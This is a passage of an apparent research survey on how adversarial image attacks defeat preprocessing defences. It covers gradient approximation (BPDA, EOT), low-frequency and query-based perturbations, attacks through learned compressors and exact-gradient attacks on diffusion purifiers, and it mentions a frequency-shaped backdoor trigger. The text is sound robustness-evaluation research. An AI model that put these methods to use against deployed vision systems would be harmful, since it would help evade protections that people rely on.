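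### Results on the early defences

The table shows how well the defended systems classified images under these attacks.

| Defence | Data | Attack | Bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | BPDA, EOT or both | l_2, 1% of the image's own norm | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | l_infinity, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | l_infinity, 0.031 | 9% |
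| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | l_2, about 4 | 55% |
| Pixel Deflection | ImageNet | BPDA | l_infinity, 4/255 | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | PGD | l_infinity, 4/255 | 0% |

In Guo and colleagues' own tests, their strongest transformation had kept accuracy above 60% at the same bound. For random resizing, the attackers counted an image as a success only if the system misclassified it in all ten runs.

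Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested Pixel Deflection and the guided denoiser. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues is a neural network with ordinary gradients, so unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together was enough to defeat it. The defence had kept 75% accuracy at the same perturbation bound against attacks that ignored the denoiser.

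None of these defeats required a structured attack. The attackers worked within ordinary l_p bounds and used gradients to find changes that survived preprocessing, without requiring the perturbation to be smooth, localised or natural-looking. The defences therefore failed against the kind of perturbation their designers had claimed to stop. Structure becomes more useful when an attacker cannot compute gradients through the preprocessor, or wants to make changes an l_p bound would forbid.

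### When a denoiser makes things worse

A learned denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can exploit its weaknesses too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, ran PGD through a denoiser and classifier together. Denoising increased the average l_1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the attacked and clean images from 7.51 to 18.68, so the attack had made the denoiser add more disturbance than it removed.

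Optimising attacks through the preprocessor matters most when the classifier is already robust. On CIFAR-10, placing a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained network could lower its accuracy under attack. Zhou and colleagues found that this was partly because denoisers are usually trained on attacks computed against the classifier alone. Retraining them on attacks against the whole system reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

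### Later defences and faulty tests

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to break the thirteen defences they examined. The defences' designers had the right techniques but often used them badly. Three of the defences change the input before classification.

ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with many restarts, but did not average over the random choices within each step. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% with a bound of 8/255. Averaging over 40 draws per step reduced it to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. The attack used during training was probably too weak to make the network much more robust.

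Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the predictions. Its designers attacked it by averaging several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had failed, and reported about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network achieved without the defence.

The robust sparse Fourier transform keeps only the strongest DCT coefficients of an image. Its designers intended it to stop attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, but they had not tried an adaptive attack. The whole transform is differentiable, so an existing attack could be optimised through it. To fool the defended network, that attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels per MNIST digit, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

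BPDA can also weaken an attack. Sabre, a preprocessor presented at a leading security conference in 2024, had a usable gradient, but its designers replaced it with the identity when they tested the defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, restored the real gradient and reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The designers then released three revised versions. One used a smoothed rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Another rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack, put it back for the final test, and measured 0%. PGD raised the accuracy of the last version, so he reversed the direction of every step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

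*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It also tests whether language-model agents can break defences after reading the paper and the code. One agent broke 75% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of those in their original research code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

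### Does more randomness help?

Some designers responded to EOT by adding more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a long series of image operations in random order and at random strengths. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Since some operations have no gradient, they trained a small network to imitate each operation and used the networks' gradients in BPDA.

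In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy was about 88%. The table gives accuracy under PGD with EOT and a perturbation bound of 16/255.

| Gradient used by the attacker | Nearly all BaRT operations | Only differentiable operations |
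|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-ins for most operations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every operation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacks that used networks trained to approximate the preprocessing operations did worse than attacks that ignored the operations. Each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. When operations are applied in series, one poor approximation can also make the gradient through the whole series inaccurate.

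Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defence of this type, using only differentiable operations and automatically tuning the strength of each. On Imagenette, the defence kept 70.8% accuracy under ordinary EOT, but a stronger attack reduced this to 6.3%. Adversarial training kept 37.1% at the same perturbation bound.

The stronger attack works mainly by making the gradient less noisy. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. The stronger attack averages the classifier's raw scores first, then raises the highest wrong-class score relative to the correct class's score. It also uses momentum from earlier steps, so that any single draw has less influence. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was much smaller, with accuracy falling from 33.8% to 29.9%.

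AutoAttack left 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette even when combined with EOT. It usually stops once it finds a misclassification, but a randomised defence may misclassify an input on one run and classify it correctly on the next. Diffusion purifiers are also randomised, and in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues they too looked more robust under AutoAttack than under PGD with EOT.

Many random defences can be broken without EOT. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) repeated earlier attacks with a single random draw per step. In every case, 200 steps of plain PGD defeated random resizing. An attack on one of Guo and colleagues' defences succeeded 99% of the time with 1,000 gradient computations, where the EOT version had used 30,000. Each step makes a new draw, so taking many steps averages out the randomness much as EOT does. EOT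 clearly helped only against defences with more randomness, such as strong Gaussian noise.

More randomness makes images harder to classify, so designers usually train the classifier on randomly transformed images until its predictions hardly depend on which transformation is drawn. But if the prediction is the same for every draw, the preprocessor no longer affects the outcome, including for an attacker.

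Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for inputs that are single numbers. The two classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, which shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out. The table gives the values of their formulas when the random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5.

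| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 17.8% | 69.1% |
| Defence, original classifier | 71.1% | 14.3% | 60.9% |
| Defence, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 16.1% | 63.8% |
| Defence, retrained classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 17.8% | 69.1% |

The defence lowers robust accuracy, and it lowers the attack success rate only because that rate excludes inputs the classifier already gets wrong. Once retraining and voting have restored clean accuracy, the apparent protection is gone.

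Gao and colleagues saw the same trade-off in real networks. They tested BaRT with up to six operations on the ten ImageNet classes. After they retrained the network on transformed images, clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack success rate approached 100%. Random preprocessing can still hinder an attacker who knows little about it and can make only a few queries.

### Preprocessors that change the image more

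Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* that BPDA depends on g(x) ≈ x, and that a preprocessor can break this condition as long as the label stays the same. Their best design compresses the image with a variant of JPEG, then randomly stretches and squeezes it over a grid. This moves pixels, so BPDA's identity approximation assigns gradients to the wrong ones. On 100 ImageNet photographs, BPDA with EOT produced the attacker's chosen label only 7% of the time, and accuracy stayed at 58%.

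However, only the identity stand-in requires g(x) ≈ x. The grid distortion has a usable gradient, so an attacker needs to approximate only the compression. Qiu and colleagues tried something similar, running EOT on the distortion alone and checking whether each result also survived compression. This succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and on 90% after about 7,400. They considered the attack too slow to be practical, since 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours and extra rounds of compression slowed it further.

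Slowing an attacker down does not make a model robust, and trial and error is an inefficient way to handle the compression. A better attack would apply the compression in the forward pass, treat it as the identity in the backward pass, and use the exact gradient of the distortion. Sitawarin's group used a similar mix of exact and approximate gradients to halve BaRT's accuracy.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports over 50% robust accuracy for a newer transformation-based defence on two ImageNet-type networks, under PGD and AutoAttack adapted with BPDA and EOT. JPEG and BaRT fell below 10% in the same test. The new result needs testing with stronger attacks, because the tuned defence on Imagenette also looked strong under ordinary EOT until a better attack reduced its accuracy to 6.3%.

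### Learned compression with realistic output

Learned compression poses the more serious challenge to these attacks. In a learned compressor, one network reduces an image to a short code and another reconstructs the image from it. Training only for closeness to the original often leaves visible flaws in the reconstruction. A compressor trained for realism also adds invented but plausible detail, such as leaf texture, so that its output looks like a natural photograph.

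*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacked several compressors placed in front of ImageNet classifiers, including CRDR, which has an adjustable level of realism. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy behind CRDR under white-box PGD with a bound of 4/255.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
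| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes attacks harder without hiding the gradient. The results partly support this. Accuracy barely fell between 100 and 400 steps, so the attack seems to have come close to the lowest accuracy it could reach. The realistic version also kept almost twice as large a share of its clean accuracy as the other version. The white-box attack was usually stronger than BPDA, which suggests that the true gradient is useful.

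The protection is modest, though. The paper compares CRDR with two adversarially trained networks only after ten attack steps, when CRDR's accuracy is 35.9% and the better network's is 33.2%. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy falls to 19.2%, whereas adversarially trained networks usually lose little accuracy when an attack runs longer. Placing CRDR in front of eleven leading robust networks lowered the accuracy of every one.

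They also found a clear case of a hidden gradient in another compressor, Hyperprior, which was not trained for realism. Accuracy was still 78.9% after 400 steps of white-box PGD at 4/255. Replacing the compressor's gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result, so the gradient was useless to the attacker. BPDA reduced accuracy to 10.9% with the identity as a stand-in for the compressor, and to 1.0% with a network trained to imitate it. Learned stand-ins had performed badly against BaRT but worked best here, so a tester has to try several kinds.

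The attacks that worked against the compressors mainly changed the edges of objects and added little noise elsewhere. This pattern emerged without the attackers specifying it, because changes along edges were more likely to survive compression.

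## Low-frequency perturbations against filters and denoisers

A smoothing filter can remove the strongest attack on an unprotected classifier and still leave the classifier open to a different attack. For example, suppose a linear classifier multiplies the pixel values of a four-pixel image by the weights (3, −1, 3, −1), adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. Before classification, a preprocessor replaces the first two pixels with their average and does the same for the last two. The attacker can change each pixel by at most e.

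| Perturbation | Change in score without the filter | Change in score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| (e, −e, e, −e) | 8e | 0 |
| (e, e, e, e) | 4e | 4e |

The alternating perturbation is the best attack on the bare classifier, because each change has the same sign as its weight. It also averages to zero within each pair, so the filter erases it. The constant shift passes through unchanged, and no perturbation does better than it against the filtered classifier, because averaging gives every pixel an effective weight of 1. The filter therefore only halves the worst case, but it would appear to give perfect protection in a test that used only the alternating perturbation.

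When e is 8 brightness levels, an attacker who reverses these signs can lower the score by 64 without the filter and by 32 with it. If filtering doesn't change the scores of clean images, the filter protects an image that scores 50 but not one that scores 20.

The two perturbations are equally large, with an l_infinity norm of e and an l_2 norm of 2e. The constant shift gets past the filter because it changes neighbouring pixels together. A classifier with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) would ignore constant shifts, but behind this filter it would give every image a score of zero. Any classifier that works behind a filter must respond to something the filter lets through, and an attacker can alter that too.

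### Confining an attack to chosen frequencies

In a real network, the attacker has to search for smooth perturbations that change the label. The usual tool is the DCT, applied to the whole image instead of JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks. A 299 by 299 image then has 299 × 299 coefficients per colour channel. The attacker chooses a mask m, which is 1 for each coefficient to keep and 0 for the rest, and filters the perturbation d:

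FreqMask(d) = IDCT(m ⊙ DCT(d))

IDCT, the inverse transform, turns coefficients back into pixels. The attacker then maximises L(f(x + FreqMask(d)), y) by gradient ascent on d. The DCT and its inverse only multiply and add, so the gradient passes through them easily.

Keeping the 32 lowest frequencies in each direction leaves 1,024 of 89,401 coefficients, or about 1%, and the finest remaining wave takes almost ten pixels to go from light to dark. Keeping 128 leaves 18%, and the finest wave takes 2.4 pixels. "Low-frequency" perturbations can therefore include fairly fine ripples as well as broad shading.

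### The competition defences

By 2018, several groups had found that smooth perturbations worked well, but the reason was unclear. The low frequencies themselves might have helped, or the mask that selected them might have helped by shrinking the space the attacker had to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated these explanations by comparing four masks that kept equal numbers of coefficients: the lowest frequencies, a middle band, the highest frequencies, and a random selection. They repeated the comparison with 256, 128, 64 and 32 frequencies in each direction.

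Sharma and colleagues targeted the four best defences from the 2017 NeurIPS competition. Each put a preprocessor in front of a group of networks, and all four groups included the same adversarially trained network. Sharma and colleagues placed each preprocessor in front of that network alone. The winning preprocessor was the denoiser guided by the classifier's responses. The others were random resizing and padding, a series of geometric changes (shear, shift, zoom and rotation), and a median filter.

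The attack was a multi-step version of FGSM that carries momentum from one step to the next, and it had ranked first among the attacks in the same competition. On 1,000 images, the attacker aimed for any wrong label with a perturbation bound of 16/255, or for one chosen label out of 1,000 with a bound of 32/255. The main test was grey-box because the attacker computed each perturbation on the adversarially trained network without any preprocessor.

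Low-frequency perturbations outperformed those from the other three masks in every setting, so a smaller search space does not explain their success. Averaged over the four defences, they also did much better than unrestricted perturbations. They succeeded as often against the network with the winning denoiser as against the same network with no preprocessor, even when the attacker wanted one particular label. The other preprocessors also added almost no protection.

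Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they instead smoothed the perturbation by blurring it with a 7 by 7 Gaussian filter or by shrinking it and enlarging it again.

Athalye and Carlini had already defeated the guided denoiser with ordinary PGD, but they needed its gradient. Here the attacker knew nothing about the denoiser and only had to guess that it would miss smooth perturbations. The guess was right, probably because the denoiser's training examples included few of them.

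Sharma and colleagues also tested whether attacks computed on four other sets of networks transferred to the adversarially trained network, with and without each preprocessor. Low-frequency attacks transferred much better when any wrong label counted as success. Attacks aimed at a chosen label mostly failed to transfer, whether low-frequency or not.

### Where the advantage disappears

On undefended networks, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one, and it did not transfer better between them. It succeeded about as often on defended networks, while the unrestricted attack did much worse there. The defences had removed weaknesses at other frequencies but left the low-frequency ones almost untouched.

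Adversarial training is partly responsible for this failure, since the network behind the preprocessors was weak against smooth perturbations. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether low-frequency perturbations are hard to defend against or whether the attacks used in training rarely explored them. The finding about the preprocessors holds either way, because it comes from comparing the same network with and without each preprocessor.

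The effect was also absent on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often a ten-step attack with a bound of 8/255 succeeded against an adversarially trained network that misclassified 12.9% of clean images.

| Frequencies kept in each direction | White-box attack | Attack computed on another adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
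| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Every restriction weakened the attack. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the images, which at 32 by 32 pixels have a much narrower range of frequencies than an ImageNet photograph. The test shows that smoothness does not help against adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but because it included no preprocessor, it does not show that a filter would stop a smooth attack there. With eight frequencies in each direction, the attacker had one sixteenth of the coefficients and still succeeded on 37% of images.

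The third limitation is visibility, which matters when an attacker must escape notice. At 16/255, people could see the smooth perturbations with 128 or fewer frequencies in each direction, though a standing woman was still recognisable as one. Sharma and colleagues considered unrestricted perturbations imperceptible even at 32/255. Because JPEG's rounding steps suit the human eye, the changes most likely to survive compression are also among the easiest to see.

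Visibility depends on the bound as well as the frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, judged low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on larger images, where they mostly used a bound of 4/255. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) tested only middle and high frequencies because low-frequency changes were too noticeable. A defence that passes a test limited to those frequencies may still be open to low-frequency attacks.

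The competition's bound of 16/255 allowed both shading and flicker. A defence claimed to withstand any change within that bound must therefore withstand the shading, whether or not people can see it.

### Attacking with queries alone

The attackers in these experiments could compute gradients on some network. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, studied an attacker who can only submit images and see whether the label is right. They modified the boundary attack, which starts from random noise that the model misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original picture.

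1. Add random noise to the current image.
2. Rescale the result so that it is no further from the original than before.
3. Move it a little closer to the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it. Otherwise, discard it and draw new noise.

The low-frequency version differs only in the first step, where it draws random values for the lowest DCT coefficients, sets the others to zero, and transforms the result back into pixels. It keeps 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32 of the frequencies in each direction. The attack tries all four fractions in parallel and repeatedly drops the less successful half.

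The attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell to 0.001, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This corresponds to an l_2 norm of about 12, or a typical change of eight brightness levels per value. On an undefended ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

The difference was much larger with a preprocessor in place. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and rounding to 3 bits, each on 1,000 images. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reduced the average error to about 0.001 against both, without information about which transformation was in use. That average is at the threshold for success, so the attack failed on some images.

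JPEG's rounding helps explain this. Suppose a perturbation changes every brightness value in an 8 by 8 block by eight levels. If the signs are random, each of the block's 64 coefficients changes by about 8. At quality 75, roughly two thirds of the rounding steps are larger than 16, and at those steps a change of 8 to a zero coefficient is rounded away. If all the signs are the same, the entire change falls on the coefficient for the block's average, which moves by 64, or eight rounding steps. The query attack also adds its noise in small amounts. When the preprocessor erases most of that noise, the model's output hardly depends on it, so the attacker learns little.

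Rounding to 3 bits acts on each pixel separately and does not filter out high frequencies, so this explanation does not cover it. One possible reason is that pixel noise pushes scattered values across rounding boundaries, turning each small step into a large, unpredictable one. Smooth noise pushes whole regions across together, which gives the attacker a more predictable response.

Smooth adversarial perturbations are also plentiful. Guo, Frank and Weinberger ran the gradient-based C&W attack on an undefended network, restricting it to fewer and fewer frequencies. The last column converts their average errors into a typical change per pixel value.

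| Share of frequencies kept in each direction | Coefficients available | Success rate | Typical change in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

With one coefficient in 64, the attack still succeeded on every image, and the perturbation was only about 1.6 times as large. An attacker therefore gives up little by avoiding the frequencies a filter removes.

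The boundary attack limits the l_2 norm, but smooth noise also helps under an l_infinity bound. Guo, Frank and Weinberger modified a second query attack to use smooth noise. This attack estimates gradients from the model's loss and changes each pixel value by at most 0.03, or just under eight intensity levels. The median number of queries needed to produce a chosen label on an undefended network fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

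### Recent attacks shaped to survive compression

Lin and colleagues found in 2026 that JPEG's apparent protection depends on which compression levels the attacker prepared for. They attacked 126 images from a test of reading text in photographs, with a bound of 8/255, and designed one of the perturbations to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. Robust accuracy was 60.1% at JPEG quality 30 and 76.7% at quality 10, so the harshest compression appeared safest. When they prepared the attack for a wider range of qualities, measured robustness at quality 20 fell. They note that tests at this bound usually assume the attacker chose the perturbation independently of the preprocessor.

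Defences against backdoors have the same weakness. To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model gives a chosen label whenever a pattern called the trigger appears. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard as the trigger. Strong JPEG compression and deleting the high-frequency DCT coefficients both suppressed it. A coarser checkerboard survived milder compression and largely restored the attack. *Checkerboard* concludes that these preprocessors worked because of the trigger's frequency and did not remove the underlying vulnerability.

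Attackers can also obtain smooth perturbations without choosing a frequency band. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters the internal code of an image generator instead of the pixels, and the generator's decoder turns the altered code into a picture. In a sample of 100 images, these perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than perturbations from pixel attacks.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

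Low-pass filters would still be useful if harmful perturbations were mostly high-frequency. Researchers disagree about whether they are, partly because they measure different things. Some measure the spectrum of finished attacks, some how strongly a model responds to each frequency, and some whether an attack confined to one band succeeds.

Pei and colleagues based FreqPure on the spectra of finished attacks, which left the lowest frequencies almost unchanged. Maiya and colleagues argue that the view of perturbations as high-frequency comes largely from CIFAR-10 and from a faulty inference. Researchers inferred that perturbations had to be high-frequency because they were hard to see and blurring seemed to stop them. Maiya and colleagues also note that removing low frequencies instead is not a fair test, because it removes much of the information that identifies the object.

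Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output responds to each frequency of a perturbation, using ResNet-18 networks and the 64 frequencies of an 8 by 8 DCT block. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 responded most strongly to high frequencies. Networks trained on ImageNet or TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of ImageNet pictures, already responded most strongly to low and middle frequencies. Attacks confined to one frequency at a time followed the same pattern. The results were similar for another type of network and for shrunken ImageNet pictures, so they concluded that the frequency of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset.

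Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the content in the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. The networks trained on larger photographs relied much more on low frequencies, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

Spectra of finished attacks can also be misleading, because PGD with an l_infinity bound uses only the gradient's sign. The sign of a smooth wave is a square wave, whose abrupt jumps between −1 and +1 add high frequencies that the gradient lacked. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their l_infinity attacks do not stay strictly within the chosen frequencies, unlike their l_2 attacks.

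Measuring a perturbation relative to the image's content can also exaggerate its high-frequency part. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) splits images repeatedly with wavelets and compares the clean and attacked versions of each band by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two signals have the same pattern. After one split, the perturbation seemed to lie in the high-frequency half. After further splits, it was most prominent in the high-frequency parts of lower-frequency bands. But natural images contain little energy at high frequencies, so the same change lowers the similarity more there. An unrelated change of size 5 lowers it to 0.999 in a band whose content has size 100, and to 0.71 in a band whose content has size 5. A perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would therefore look high-frequency by this measure.

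### How the model changes the answer

The frequencies of adversarial perturbations also depend on the network. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on images with the high frequencies removed, so that they learned to rely on low ones. If vulnerability came mainly from high frequencies, these networks should have been more robust. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary images and under 20-step white-box PGD with a bound of 8/255.

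| Data | Training | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-frequency images | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 81.98% | 51.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 60.48% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low-frequency images | 55.76% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 46.64% | 23.33% |

Training on low frequencies alone gave no protection. The perturbations became smoother, because PGD follows the gradient to whichever frequencies the network is sensitive to. This is strong evidence against relying on a low-pass filter, even with retraining. The experiment also covers CIFAR-10, where high-frequency perturbations normally do the most damage.

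Architecture may also matter. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered attacked images, gradually letting through higher frequencies. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small neighbourhoods, had nearly the same accuracy on clean and attacked images at the lowest frequencies. As higher frequencies returned, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another, already lost 10 to 20 points at low frequencies. The researchers therefore advise defenders to focus on middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, and on low and middle ones for transformers.

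This advice needs care because it describes attacks that had no filter to overcome. The networks trained by Huang, Lin and colleagues were also convolutional, and PGD easily found low-frequency perturbations for them once those were the ones that worked.

### The evidence from CLIP

The best recent evidence for the high-frequency view comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions and is the visual part of many larger systems. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in four versions of CLIP, 89 to 95% of the gradient's energy lies at middle and high frequencies. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a bound of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. The low-frequency attacks also left visible waves in the image.

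The first figure is less striking given that there are far more high frequencies than low ones. If the low band is a circle with a radius of 40, as in their own filter, it covers 10% of the spectrum of a 224 by 224 image and 4.5% for a 336 by 336 image. The low band's measured share of the energy was 10 to 11% for three versions of CLIP at the smaller size and 5.2% for the one at the larger size, so the energy would be spread almost evenly over all frequencies.

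Nie, Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that low-frequency attacks are inefficient. They consider the direction g that would bring the model's response to an image closer to its response to a smoothed copy, and show that

⟨g, d⟩ ≈ −‖J P d‖²

where d is the perturbation, P keeps only its high frequencies, and J describes how the model responds to small changes. The result is negative, so smoothing and attacking pull in opposite directions. But the argument assumes from the start that d is mostly high-frequency. If d is smooth, P d is close to zero and the conflict disappears.

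The comparison between 16/255 and 2/255 is more persuasive because it measures actual attacks. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. With a bound of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 81.25% of 400 examples when unrestricted, 82.25% when confined to high frequencies and 79.0% when confined to low ones. The largest gap is 13 examples, which could be chance.

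The two studies used different models and tasks, but the size of the bound may explain much of their disagreement. Nie, Zhang and colleagues found low-frequency changes especially weak below 4/255. At such small bounds, an attacker may have to use the frequencies the model is most sensitive to. At 8/255, a common bound in tests of defences, changes in either band may be large enough to succeed.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues used their findings to build a defence that compares CLIP's internal representation of an image with that of a smoothed copy, and treats the image as attacked if the two differ too much. It then adjusts the suspect image in three steps, moving its representation towards that of the smoothed copy and away from its original representation. On ImageNet, the defence kept 58.9% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, while clean accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 62.5%.

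However, the attack objectives they describe use CLIP's responses without the defence, and this seems to have affected some of the results. On scene photographs, accuracy was higher under PGD at 4/255 (43.8%) than without an attack (39.8%). The perturbation had apparently helped the defence reach the right answer, which an attacker who knew about the defence would avoid. Nie, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on attacks being mid-to-high-frequency. When they tested it against a change to the colours of the whole image, which survives smoothing, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.7%.

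## Diffusion purification under exact gradients and low-frequency attacks

DiffPure adds noise to an input, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Nie and colleagues reported in 2022 that it achieved 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with perturbations bounded by 8/255. Their attack used approximate gradients, so the result did not show how accurate DiffPure would be against an attack using exact gradients.

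Kang, Song and Li (2023) described three obstacles to a better test in *DiffAttack*. The long chain of computations can make gradients vanish or grow without limit, the random noise makes them unstable, and computing them takes too much memory. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the loss, which requires the intermediate results of every layer. DiffPure runs a deep network 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image, so the software would have to store the intermediate results of all 100 runs at once.

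Early attacks approximated the gradients. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, and others used BPDA. A third approach computes gradients on a surrogate purifier, which covers the same range of noise in about ten large steps instead of 100 small ones.

Checkpointing gives exact gradients with little memory:

1. Run the purifier forwards and store only the image after each step, along with the random noise used.
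2. Go to the last step, reload the image that entered it, and recompute that single step with all its intermediate results.
3. Compute the gradient for that step, discard the intermediate results, and repeat for the step before.

This slows the attack, because every step runs twice. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports constant memory use and about double the running time. Ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps of a purifier that needs 1,500.

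DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, introduced a form of checkpointing to attacks on diffusion purifiers. It also added a second loss, which pushes each image in the reverse stage away from the image at the same noise level in the forward stage. This loss acts at many points along the chain, so its gradient passes through fewer steps than the classifier's. DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9%.

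### Errors in the gradients

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) examined the earlier attacks and found that even those meant to follow exact gradients did not. The paper's DiffGrad module corrects the errors, and the paper measures the effect of each one on a single CIFAR-10 image.

The most surprising error came from rounding. The library that probably ran several of the earlier attacks stored the current time t in one number format, while the checkpointing code stored it in another. The two copies of t diverged over the 100 steps, so the backward pass recomputed each step at a slightly wrong time. At DiffPure's usual noise level, the resulting gradient error was as large as the gradient.

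Earlier attacks also miscalculated the gradient for guided purifiers such as GDMP, a relative of DiffPure that steers each reverse step towards the input to preserve the image's content. The input therefore affects the output both as the starting point and through the steering. The attacks ignored the steering, and for GDMP the resulting error was many times larger than the true gradient.

DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, purified the image in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger, which again gave an error about as large as the gradient. Most attackers also averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 random draws, but Kassis and colleagues found that it kept getting steadier up to about 64.

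The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when testers purified each finished attack image once. The figures come from several papers that used different test images.

| Gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | – |
| BPDA | – | 75.6% |
| Surrogate purifier | 48.3% | 24.5% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% | – |
| Earlier checkpointing attack | 62.1% | – |
| DiffGrad, ten attack steps | 48.1% | 19.5% |

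Against DiffPure, DiffGrad's corrected gradients were no more effective than the surrogate or DiffAttack, although its attack took only ten steps and some of the others took up to 100. Much of the drop in DiffPure's accuracy from 70.6% had therefore already happened by 2023. The correction mattered more for GDMP, where the steering gradients had been missing. It also helped against DiffPure under stricter scoring, where accuracy was 43.8% against the surrogate and 39.5% against DiffGrad.

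### What the theorem proves

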